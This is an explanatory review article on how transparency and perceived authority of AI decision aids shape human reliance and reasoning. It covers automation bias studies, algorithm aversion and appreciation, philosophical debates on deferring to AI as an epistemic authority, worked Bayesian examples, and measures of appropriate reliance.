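# How AI Transparency and Perceived Authority Affect Human Reasoning in Decision Support

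## What are transparency, perceived authority and rationality in decision support?

In decision support, a computer system advises a person who makes the final decision. The system may be a formula that forecasts sales, a warning panel in a cockpit or a language model that answers in prose. The person may be a pilot, a doctor or someone choosing a pension. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long examined how such advice affects people's decisions. Two features of the advice affect how well the person reasons. Transparency is how much the person can see of the system and its reasons. Perceived authority is how far the person believes the system is better placed than they are to know the answer.

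Suppose a hiring manager uses software to screen forty applications for one post. On Monday it shows "Do not interview" beside a candidate's name. On Tuesday it shows the same verdict with two reasons, gaps in employment and no experience with the firm's accounting package. On Wednesday it gives no reasons and instead displays "As a specialist in talent assessment, I advise against this candidate." The candidate, the software and the verdict are the same on all three days. On Tuesday, though, the manager can check the CV for the gaps. On Wednesday she has nothing more to check than she had on Monday, and she may feel less entitled to disagree. If she rejects the candidate all three times, she may have reasoned differently each time.

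### Transparency

Transparency means making information about an AI system available to its user. For software that assesses job applicants, the information can concern the model as a whole (the vendor trained it on the careers of past employees), its reliability (seven in ten of last year's recommended candidates passed probation), or a single output (employment gaps counted against this applicant). An explanation is a stated or displayed reason for a single output. A track record helps a hiring manager decide how much to rely on the software across forty applications, but it does little to help her spot which of the forty assessments is wrong. An explanation might help with that, but it doesn't show how often the software errs.

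An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Suppose the software marked the candidate down for her postcode, and a separate text generator then wrote the explanation about employment gaps. The manager can confirm the gaps on the CV, but that doesn't tell her why the software rejected the candidate. If she is deciding whether to interview the candidate, a true and relevant fact is useful wherever it came from. If she is deciding whether to rely on the software, she needs a faithful explanation, and a merely plausible one can mislead her badly. Similarly, a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, can read like a derivation without having determined the answer.

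### Authority

Wednesday's wording may raise the software's perceived authority, but it does not raise the software's warranted authority, which is the degree to which the software really is better placed than the manager to judge the question. Political philosophers make a similar distinction for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates de facto authority, which roughly means that people accept the authority, from authority in the normative sense.

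The same encyclopedia distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A doctor's diagnosis is an example of the first kind. The logician Józef Maria Bocheński called the two kinds epistemic and deontic authority, and *Bocheński on authority* (2013) gives the teacher as the typical epistemic authority and the employer as the typical deontic authority. The article also separates epistemic authority from infallibility. This distinction is relevant to AI, since a source can deserve deference and still sometimes be wrong.

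Any authority that screening software has of its own is epistemic. An employer can also give it practical authority, for example by requiring managers to justify in writing every interview that goes against its recommendation. A manager may then comply even though she thinks the recommendation is wrong, and someone who sees only her decisions could not tell whether she agreed with it. This is one reason to distinguish reliance, which is acting on the advice, from trust, which is an attitude towards the adviser.

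### Rationality

People can mean at least three things when they call an aided decision rational. They may mean that it was accurate, or that the person's confidence was calibrated, so that roughly 70% of the candidates she was 70% sure about turned out as she expected. They may also mean that she used a sound process, in which she looked at the relevant evidence, including evidence against the advice, and gave it the weight it deserved.

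Accurate decisions, well-calibrated trust and careful reasoning don't always go together. If the software is very good, a manager who copies every verdict without reading the CVs will make accurate decisions, and if she knows how often it is right, her trust in it may be well calibrated too. A colleague who reads all forty CVs carefully may decide less accurately. Copying the software can be rational, because deferring to a source with an excellent record can be a well-founded policy when checking is slow. But the manager needs grounds for that policy, and the appearance of expertise isn't enough. Formal measures of reliance are designed to distinguish these cases.

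### Three links, and why their sum is uncertain

Transparency may aid scrutiny. Tuesday's reasons give the manager two things to look up.

Transparency may also raise perceived authority. Experts give reasons, so a user who sees reasons alongside the software's advice may believe the software is competent, whether or not she reads them.

And perceived authority may reduce scrutiny. The surer she is that the software knows better, the less point she will see in checking it.

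Transparency can affect scrutiny both directly and through perceived authority, and the two effects can oppose each other. Let *a* be the direct effect of transparency on scrutiny, *b* its effect on perceived authority, and *c* the effect of perceived authority on scrutiny. In the simplest linear model, the total effect of transparency on scrutiny is *a* + *bc*. If *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.4, the total is +0.1, and transparency makes people check more. If *c* is −0.8 instead, the total is −0.1, and they check less. The direction of the total effect therefore depends on the sizes of *a*, *b* and *c*, which probably vary with the task. Reasons that the user can verify in seconds should make *a* large. Reasons beyond the user's competence may leave *a* near zero and still increase perceived authority. Even the sign of *b* is uncertain, because an explanation may also reveal the system's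 mistakes.

Scrutiny also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the software is right about 80 candidates in 100 and the manager, after careful reading, overturns 25 of its verdicts. If 15 of those verdicts were wrong, she finishes with 85 correct decisions. If only 10 were wrong, she finishes with 75, five fewer than if she had accepted every verdict. Her effort is the same in both cases, but the result depends on her discrimination, which is her ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

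### Automation bias

Research on the last of these links, from perceived authority to scrutiny, began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, became concerned that cockpit computers were removing some kinds of human error but producing new ones. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots who flew simulated scenarios in computerised cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The paper traced this bias to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

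The clearest early numbers come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies. Skitka gave 80 undergraduates flight-like tasks. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

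Of the six events without an announcement, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Aided students were more accurate overall, however, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. Someone who followed every instruction from the aid perfectly and did nothing else would have scored 88, so the aided group did about as well as if they had obeyed it blindly, even though perfectly accurate instruments were on the same screen. Total scores alone would show the improvement but not the decline in how students made decisions.

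Skitka's results also complicate the idea that people defer to an aid because they think highly of it. On average, the students put the accuracy of the aid's instructions at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, and all of them recalled that the gauges were accurate. They still acted on the aid, the source they rated lower. Skitka considered two explanations: people may never look at the other evidence once an instruction appears, or they may see it and discount it. A display that puts the evidence in front of them might help in the first case but won't in the second. Under either explanation, people can fail to scrutinize an aid's instructions even when they don't see it as much of an authority, at least among students doing a busy and artificial task.

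The concern has since moved from cockpits and control rooms to AI in general. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes a range of harms to automation bias, from false legal accusations to deaths.

### Algorithm aversion

Other research started from the opposite complaint, that people ignore statistical formulas that predict better than they do. In the first study of *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave 361 people a task similar to the hiring manager's. Participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the paid forecasts, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true outcomes, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Each participant then chose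 whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the paper's five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's records, and the model had done better for 83% of them. Yet people who saw both records were among the least likely to bet on the model. The model was the better choice; in the admissions task, its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. In every study that varied what people saw, confidence in the model dropped after they saw it err, while confidence in the human forecaster fell clearly in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion" and attribute it partly to people's harsher reaction to the algorithm's mistakes.

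Showing people a track record is a form of transparency about reliability. Here the track record was truthful and relevant, but it lowered perceived authority where warranted authority was high and led people to a choice that cost them money. This makes *b* negative, so it is hard to assume that more information about an AI system brings perceived and warranted authority closer together.

### The judge-advisor experiment and algorithm appreciation

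*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that this work was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Participants who had seen no performance record chose the model more often than they chose the human. Even so, later authors often cited the work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

To measure how people treat algorithmic advice before any such disappointment, Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor experiment. A person (the judge) gives an answer, sees advice, and answers again. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

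weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the hiring manager scores a candidate at 60, sees a score of 80 from the software and revises hers to 65, she has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the software's score, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. When the adviser is one other person picked at random, a judge who wants to be accurate should generally move about halfway toward the advice, but people typically move 30 to 35% of the way.

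The design suits the study of authority because the experimenter can vary the named source of the advice while keeping its quality fixed. In the first experiment of Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants (he weighed 164). Some read that it was the average of other people's estimates, others that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. People gave the advice a weight of 0.30 under the human description and 0.45 under the algorithmic one. The corresponding weights were 0.21 and 0.37 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.26 and 0.38 for predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues called this effect algorithm appreciation. Asked to predict the attraction result, 119 researchers in their field expected, on average,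 that people would give more weight to the human advice.

Relying more on the advice when it was described as algorithmic made the weight guesses more accurate, because the advice was nearly perfect and everybody underused it. Confidence also rose more under the algorithmic description, from 71 to 80 on a 100-point scale, compared with 71 to 75 under the human one. Some of that rise was justified, since those people had moved closer to the truth. But they moved further because of the description, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the extra reliance was rational. If the estimate had been poor, the same description might have made their guesses worse. Weight on advice measures how far people move, and a single figure cannot show whether they would have moved less for bad advice. The design also makes every judge think before the advice arrives, whereas the manager with a verdict already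 on her screen does not have to.

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Most attempts to reconcile aversion with appreciation explain the difference by context. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but job interviews tend not to, because applicants want someone to see them as individuals. A manager and a candidate may well view the same software differently. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*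 (2025), covers 76,142 participants and finds a slight average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but argues that this aversion changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

Whether people prefer human or AI advice also seems to depend on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who had to act on advice preferred it from humans, while bystanders who only judged it rated AI advice as equally valid. Similarly, MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) notes that the 163 studies found more appreciation of AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. Skitka's students are an exception, since they underrated their aid but followed its advice anyway. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional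 Search?* (2026), a study of how people search for live events, still describes a literature with findings in both directions.

Most of this work tests whether people lean towards the machine or the human, not whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Unlike the hiring manager on Tuesday, the forecasters in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues saw no reason for any particular forecast. They saw only whether the model had been right.

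## When is it rational to follow an AI, and how is that measured?

Suppose the hiring manager reads a CV, decides that the candidate deserves an interview, and then sees "Do not interview" on her screen. She knows that the software has a better record than she does. She could replace her own opinion with the software's verdict, or she could weigh the verdict as evidence alongside what she read. Philosophers who study expertise disagree about which is rational. Most of them had human experts in mind, but their arguments also apply to AI, and simple arithmetic settles part of the dispute.

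### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski defends replacement, a position philosophers call preemptionism, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her Preemption Thesis, as Christoph Jäger states it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), is that when someone learns that an epistemic authority believes a claim, she should believe it too, and the fact that the authority believes it should replace all her earlier reasons for or against the claim. On this view, the manager may still remember the CV, but what she read in it no longer counts. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) notes that Zagzebski drew on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

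The main argument for preemptionism, which Lange (2025) sets out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is based on track records. If an authority reliably outperforms you, you do best by aligning with it. A half-measure, such as balancing your evidence against the authority's, risks making you less accurate. Suppose the software judges 80 of 100 candidates correctly and the manager judges 65 correctly. If she always follows the software, she will get 80 right. If she sometimes overrides it on a feeling unrelated to who is right, she will get between 65 and 80 right.

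This argument is good when the manager can't tell which of the software's verdicts are wrong, but weaker when her own reasons give her some idea.

On the total evidence view, a person should give an authority's word a lot of weight but consider it together with their other reasons. Jäger supports this view partly with cases where the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it. Under the Preemption Thesis, her proof stops counting, and she should believe the theorem because the professor does. That seems to leave her worse off. Katherine Dormandy's *Epistemic Authority: Preemptive Reasons or Proper Basing?* (2018) challenges the track-record argument. She argues that believing on an authority's word together with one's other reasons, if done properly, leads to truth as reliably as preempting does, and in some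 ways more so. Lange also counts Jennifer Lackey as a supporter of the total evidence view, but Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both the policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and the policy of always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's.

Preemptionists also have to explain how anyone identifies an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. Even if the manager sets aside her own opinion of this candidate, she still needs her reasons for thinking the software reliable, because they are her basis for deferring to it.

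### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, which would probably exclude today's software. Rico Hauswald (*Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, 2025) is among those who require only that the source be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange follows him and argues that some AI systems may qualify, since they outperform experts in narrow fields and already serve as advisers.

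In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, places Hauswald among writers who revise concepts made for humans to fit AI. One such concept is testimony, which philosophers usually define by the speaker's intention to communicate.

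For someone who only wants to know what to believe, much of this dispute is about the meaning of "authority". It is rational to believe a thermometer over one's own skin, even though nobody can hold it accountable. An AI can therefore have warranted authority without being accountable. Accountability may still matter indirectly, since it gives human experts a reason to take care in unfamiliar cases.

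Lange accepts that AI can have authority but rejects preemption for it. He argues that the familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Human experts sometimes overlook reasons that a layperson has. If an AI has an impressive record, its users may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and so discard them more readily. People can also become stuck with a bad authority, and Lange thinks an AI shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that help people recognize a bad expert. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict gives up her grounds for the diagnosis and gets none in return.

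The last two objections apply most clearly to systems that return only a verdict. A language model can also give reasons and sound hesitant. Whether this helps the user depends on whether the reasons reflect how the model reached its verdict, and whether it sounds more hesitant when it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the reasons and hesitation can mislead the user.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes that a user defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, and withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions:

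- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated. The vendor may have tested the software on sales staff when the post is for an accountant.
- Evidence suggests that the AI has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, as when the manager has spoken to a referee.

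Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to preemption with exceptions. In an ordinary case, the manager looks for four warning signs and defers if she finds none. This is much less work than weighing all the evidence, which may be a point in its favour.

Transparency could also help the manager apply these conditions. She needs to know where the vendor tested the software, what errors it has made, and the views of other good sources. She also needs a faithful explanation of which factors the software used for this candidate. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the requirements for justified deference, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

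### A worked example

Suppose each question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance. The AI is right 80% of the time. The person is right 90% of the time in her strong cases, which make up a fifth of the total, and 59% of the time in the rest. Whether she errs on a question has no bearing on whether the AI does. She knows which cases are her strong ones.

Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right and *q* the person's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and by Bayes's rule

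probability that the AI is right = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

In a strong case this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so she should override the AI. In any other case it is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.118), or 74%, so she should follow it.

| | Strong cases (1 in 5) | Other cases (4 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 90% | 59% |
| AI right | 80% | 80% |
| AI right when the two disagree | 31% | 74% |
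| Shared answer right when they agree | 97% | 85% |
| Best response to disagreement | Override the AI | Follow the AI |

If she keeps her own answer in the strong cases and takes the AI's in the others, she is right in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82% of cases. She would be right in 80% if she always followed the AI and about 65% if she always relied on herself.

So treating the AI as an authority on everything lowers her accuracy by two percentage points. A preemptionist can fairly reply that the AI isn't an authority for her in the strong cases, where it is worse placed than she is, so she was never supposed to defer there. Deferring only in the other cases also gives 82%. The two views then recommend the same answers but differ over confidence. Someone who has discarded her own reasons will be 80% sure of every verdict she adopts. Someone who kept them will be 85% sure when she had reached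 the same answer as the AI and 74% sure when she had not, so she knows which verdicts to check again, or to leave open if she may withhold judgement.

Both views depend on her knowing which cases are strong. When she overrides the AI in a strong case, her accuracy is on average 10 points higher than the AI's (90% against 80%). When she overrides it in an ordinary case that she mistakes for a strong one, her accuracy is 21 points lower (59% against 80%). Because there are four times as many ordinary cases, she would do better to follow the AI blindly if she made that mistake in more than about 12% of them. This kind of self-knowledge is hard to acquire. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation at TU Delft, found that people's misjudgements of the AI's competence and of their own can lead to overreliance and underreliance.

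Whether it is rational to follow an AI also depends on the pattern of its errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors from random ones, which have no pattern that anyone could detect. If every error is random, a person who cares about performance should always rely on the AI when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. Deciding case by case can improve performance only if some errors are systematic.

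### If the person and the AI share their errors

The example assumed that the person's errors and the AI's were independent. Suppose instead that they overlap as much as possible. In 100 strong cases, the person and the AI are then both right in 80 and both wrong in 10, and only the person is right in the other 10. She still scores 90% by trusting herself, so selective deference still gives 82% overall. But agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. When the two agree in a strong case, they are right 80 times in 90, or 89% of the time, down from 97%. In the other cases the figure drops from 85% to 75%. If a manager learned to assess candidates from the same past decisions that the vendor used to train the software, its agreement should not make her much more confident.

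Selective deference fails if the person and the AI find the same cases easy. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time in the person's strong cases and about 76% of the time elsewhere, for the same 80% average. It is then better than she is in both kinds of case. If she still overrides it where she feels strongest, she scores 79%, one point less than if she had deferred blindly. Overriding the AI helps her only in the kinds of case where she is more accurate than it is.

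### People's beliefs compared with Bayes's rule

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how well people form the beliefs they need to defer to an AI selectively. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, and set its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about images. Each task had ten trials, and the order of the tasks varied. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

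The benchmark treats a belief as if it came from a number of imagined past results. Let *S* be that number. After the first answer, a Bayesian's belief should change by

(outcome − belief) / (*S* + 1)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who puts the AI at 60%, as firmly as if she had seen ten results, should move to about 63.6% after one correct answer. Biswas and colleagues inferred *S* for each person by asking how her estimate would change after one correct or one wrong answer. People then updated in the right direction but by only about half the Bayesian amount (a slope of 0.52). In the example, the belief would rise by 1.9 points instead of 3.6.

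People reacted more slowly here than in research on algorithm aversion, where seeing a model err was enough to put them off it. But the pooled slope combines successes and failures, so it can't show whether people reacted more strongly to one than to the other.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from rationality because they hold that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, because if some AI systems are generally better than others, a system's success at planning trips is some evidence of how well it will answer questions about images. The carry-over is still relevant to Lange's condition about domains, since people extend their beliefs about a system beyond the domain in which they got to know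 it, and a general-purpose chatbot gives them little indication of where that domain ends.

People handed over more decisions when they thought the AI was accurate and fewer when they felt confident in themselves. Each belief had an effect with the other held constant, which suggests that people weighed the AI's ability against their own, as they should. However, the conditions were favourable because participants saw the correct answer after every trial, whereas a hiring manager never finds out how the candidates she rejected would have done.

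### Why accuracy is not enough

Counting how many of people's final decisions are right doesn't fully show whether they follow an AI sensibly. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-answer items and gets 800 right. A user accepts 720 of its right answers and 120 of its wrong ones. After the designers add explanations, she accepts 775 right answers and 160 wrong ones. Her correct final decisions rise from 800 to 815, but she also accepts 40 more wrong answers.

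| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 800 | 720 (90%) | 775 (97%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| AI errors caught | 80 | 40 |
| Final accuracy | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. It rises from 80.0% to 81.5%, although the user now catches half as many of the AI's errors. She accepts more of the advice, right or wrong, and because most of it is right, her accuracy improves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that this can happen, and also warn against looking at acceptance alone. If an AI is right in 7 cases of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations, she may make anywhere from 4 to 10 correct decisions, depending on which 7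 she accepts.

Signal detection theory separates readiness to accept advice from the ability to judge it. Psychologists use it to describe how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty. Here the signal is right advice. Suppose that each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is

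*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means that she can't tell right advice from wrong at all. Without explanations, *d′* is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. With them it is 1.86 − 0.84 = 1.02. The explanations have left her discrimination where it was and lowered her threshold.

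The extra accuracy is real. When four-fifths of the advice is right, a user who only wants to maximise accuracy should set a low threshold for accepting it, and the best threshold for someone with this *d′* is almost exactly where the user ended up. If all mistakes are equally bad, she is following the AI about as well as her discrimination allows. But one kind of mistake is often worse than the other. With the explanations, she accepted 55 more right answers but missed 40 more errors. If missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, she did better without them. And if her employer put her there to catch the AI's errors, the explanations made her worse at that job, because she now catches half as many.

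*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result with AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it gave its advice in separate parts. But the study found no evidence that explanations affected people differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the researchers caution against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. People correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show the loss of caught errors seen in the invented case.

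### What the person would have done alone

The 1,000-item counts leave something out. A user who accepts right advice may have reached the same answer already, and one with a high *d′* may be solving the problems herself and paying no attention to the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the judge-advisor design, which records a first answer before the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They summarise the rest in two ratios:

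- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person started wrong and got right advice, the share in which she switched to it.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which she started right and got wrong advice, the share in which she kept her answer.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second. Someone who never listens scores the reverse.

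RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the important features, meaning people took more of the advice that would correct them. Explanations with examples also produced a lower RSR than no explanation, meaning people rejected less of the advice that would mislead them.

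A perfect score on both ratios is an odd target, though, because someone who reasons well can still have a low RSR. The person in the worked example follows the best policy open to her. In 1,000 cases, she starts wrong and gets right advice about 278 times, and she switches in 262 of those, for a RAIR of 94%. She starts right and gets wrong advice about 130 times, and she keeps her answer in only 36 of those, for an RSR of 28%. In the other 94, her evidence was weak but happened to be right, and she had no way of knowing that, so deferring was rational.

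Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten used the older approach, which looks only at whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Under this approach, people who accept wrong advice count as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake without the AI. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two asked whether the AI's influence on people had been beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the studies. Twenty of the 22 relied on novices, so there is little evidence on whether the measures work the same way with professionals.

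Twenty of the studies also asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues have reservations about this design because in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI's recommendation arrives, and because people who have committed to a first guess may cling to it.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is not a good substitute for either approach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often people followed the AI's advice (*r* = 0.43), accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who reported relying on the AI more also used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less.

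### A rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. People who work with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who break down the errors find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people followed it too much.

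Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each is right in such cases. The rational benchmark is her expected score when she chooses between the two answers in each case. The rational baseline is her expected score if she must always follow the same source. In the worked example, the benchmark is 82% and the baseline is 80%, so combining the person with the AI can add at most two percentage points.

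They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. For the ideal decision-maker in the example it is 87%. Each real person then gets a third yardstick, the best score that anyone could reach with her reliance level. It splits her shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

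Suppose one user always follows the AI and scores 80%, the best possible score for someone who never overrides it. Her whole shortfall is therefore reliance loss. Her colleague follows the AI in 87% of disagreements, exactly as often as he should, but he chooses which ones at random and scores 78%. He has no reliance loss, but his discrimination loss is nearly twice the available gain. Training him to trust the AI more or less would not address this loss, because he needs help seeing which cases to override.

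The framework measures both losses in units of payoff, so it also gives little weight to mistakes that barely affect the payoff. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance has the same expected payoff, and a measure that counts deviations from the ideal level would wrongly indicate a problem.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, because explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination, meaning that people followed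 the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users see where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show people improving on the AI, whatever explanations it offered.

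The discrimination loss may be overstated. When cases are as varied as written questions, each one is unique, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right "in cases like this one". For their main results, Guo and colleagues calculated the benchmark as if a rational person could have known the outcomes in the data. This makes the benchmark an upper limit, and some bad luck is counted as poor discrimination. They report that their conclusions held when they used a lower estimate of the benchmark, calculated by grouping similar cases together.

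In their framework, an explanation that the system derives from the case and its own recommendation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, who has already made perfect use of both. If such explanations help real people, it is because people miss things, run out of time or don't know where the AI tends to fail.

All of these measures require a correct answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a user asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, a researcher can record whether she thought about the advice and whether she followed it, but has no agreed way to count the errors she caught.

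## Which theories connect transparency, authority and reasoning?

Two people can rely too much on an AI to the same degree for different reasons. One hiring manager thinks her screening software is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. Her colleague knows the true figure, but he has thirty more CVs to review before lunch, so he clicks "accept". Showing them the software's record might help her, but he already knows how accurate it is.

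Five theories, or families of theories, try to explain such behaviour. They predict different results when the software follows the verdict "Do not interview" with two reasons, the gaps in employment and the missing experience with the accounting package.

### Trust calibration

Researchers who study industrial and cockpit automation often use trust to explain why people rely on a system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In its model, information about a system shapes a person's beliefs about it, which shape her trust and then her intention to rely on it. She acts on that intention unless something prevents her. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or be so confident in her own skill that she prefers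 manual control. Reliance also affects later trust, because someone who stops using a system she distrusts never sees the successes that might change her mind.

Trust can rest on a system's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it (seven in ten of the candidates a hiring tool recommended last year passed probation). Process is how it works (the tool compares each CV with those of past employees). Purpose is why its designers built it (to screen applicants for sales jobs). People can infer one from another. A manager who knows that the vendor built the tool for sales jobs can guess that it will do worse with accountants before seeing it make a mistake.

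Trust should match what the system can do, but trust that matches only on average can still be unhelpful. Suppose the software is right about 90% of sales candidates and 60% of accountants, and the manager assesses equal numbers of each. She trusts it as if it were right about 76% of the sales candidates and 74% of the accountants. Her trust is well calibrated overall, because it averages 75%, the same as the software's capability. But a 30-point difference in capability changes her trust by only 2 points, which Lee and See call poor resolution. They also want trust to have specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of the system and changes when circumstances do. In Guo and colleagues' terms, calibration mainly guards against reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires resolution and specificity, because the manager has to trust some verdicts more than others.

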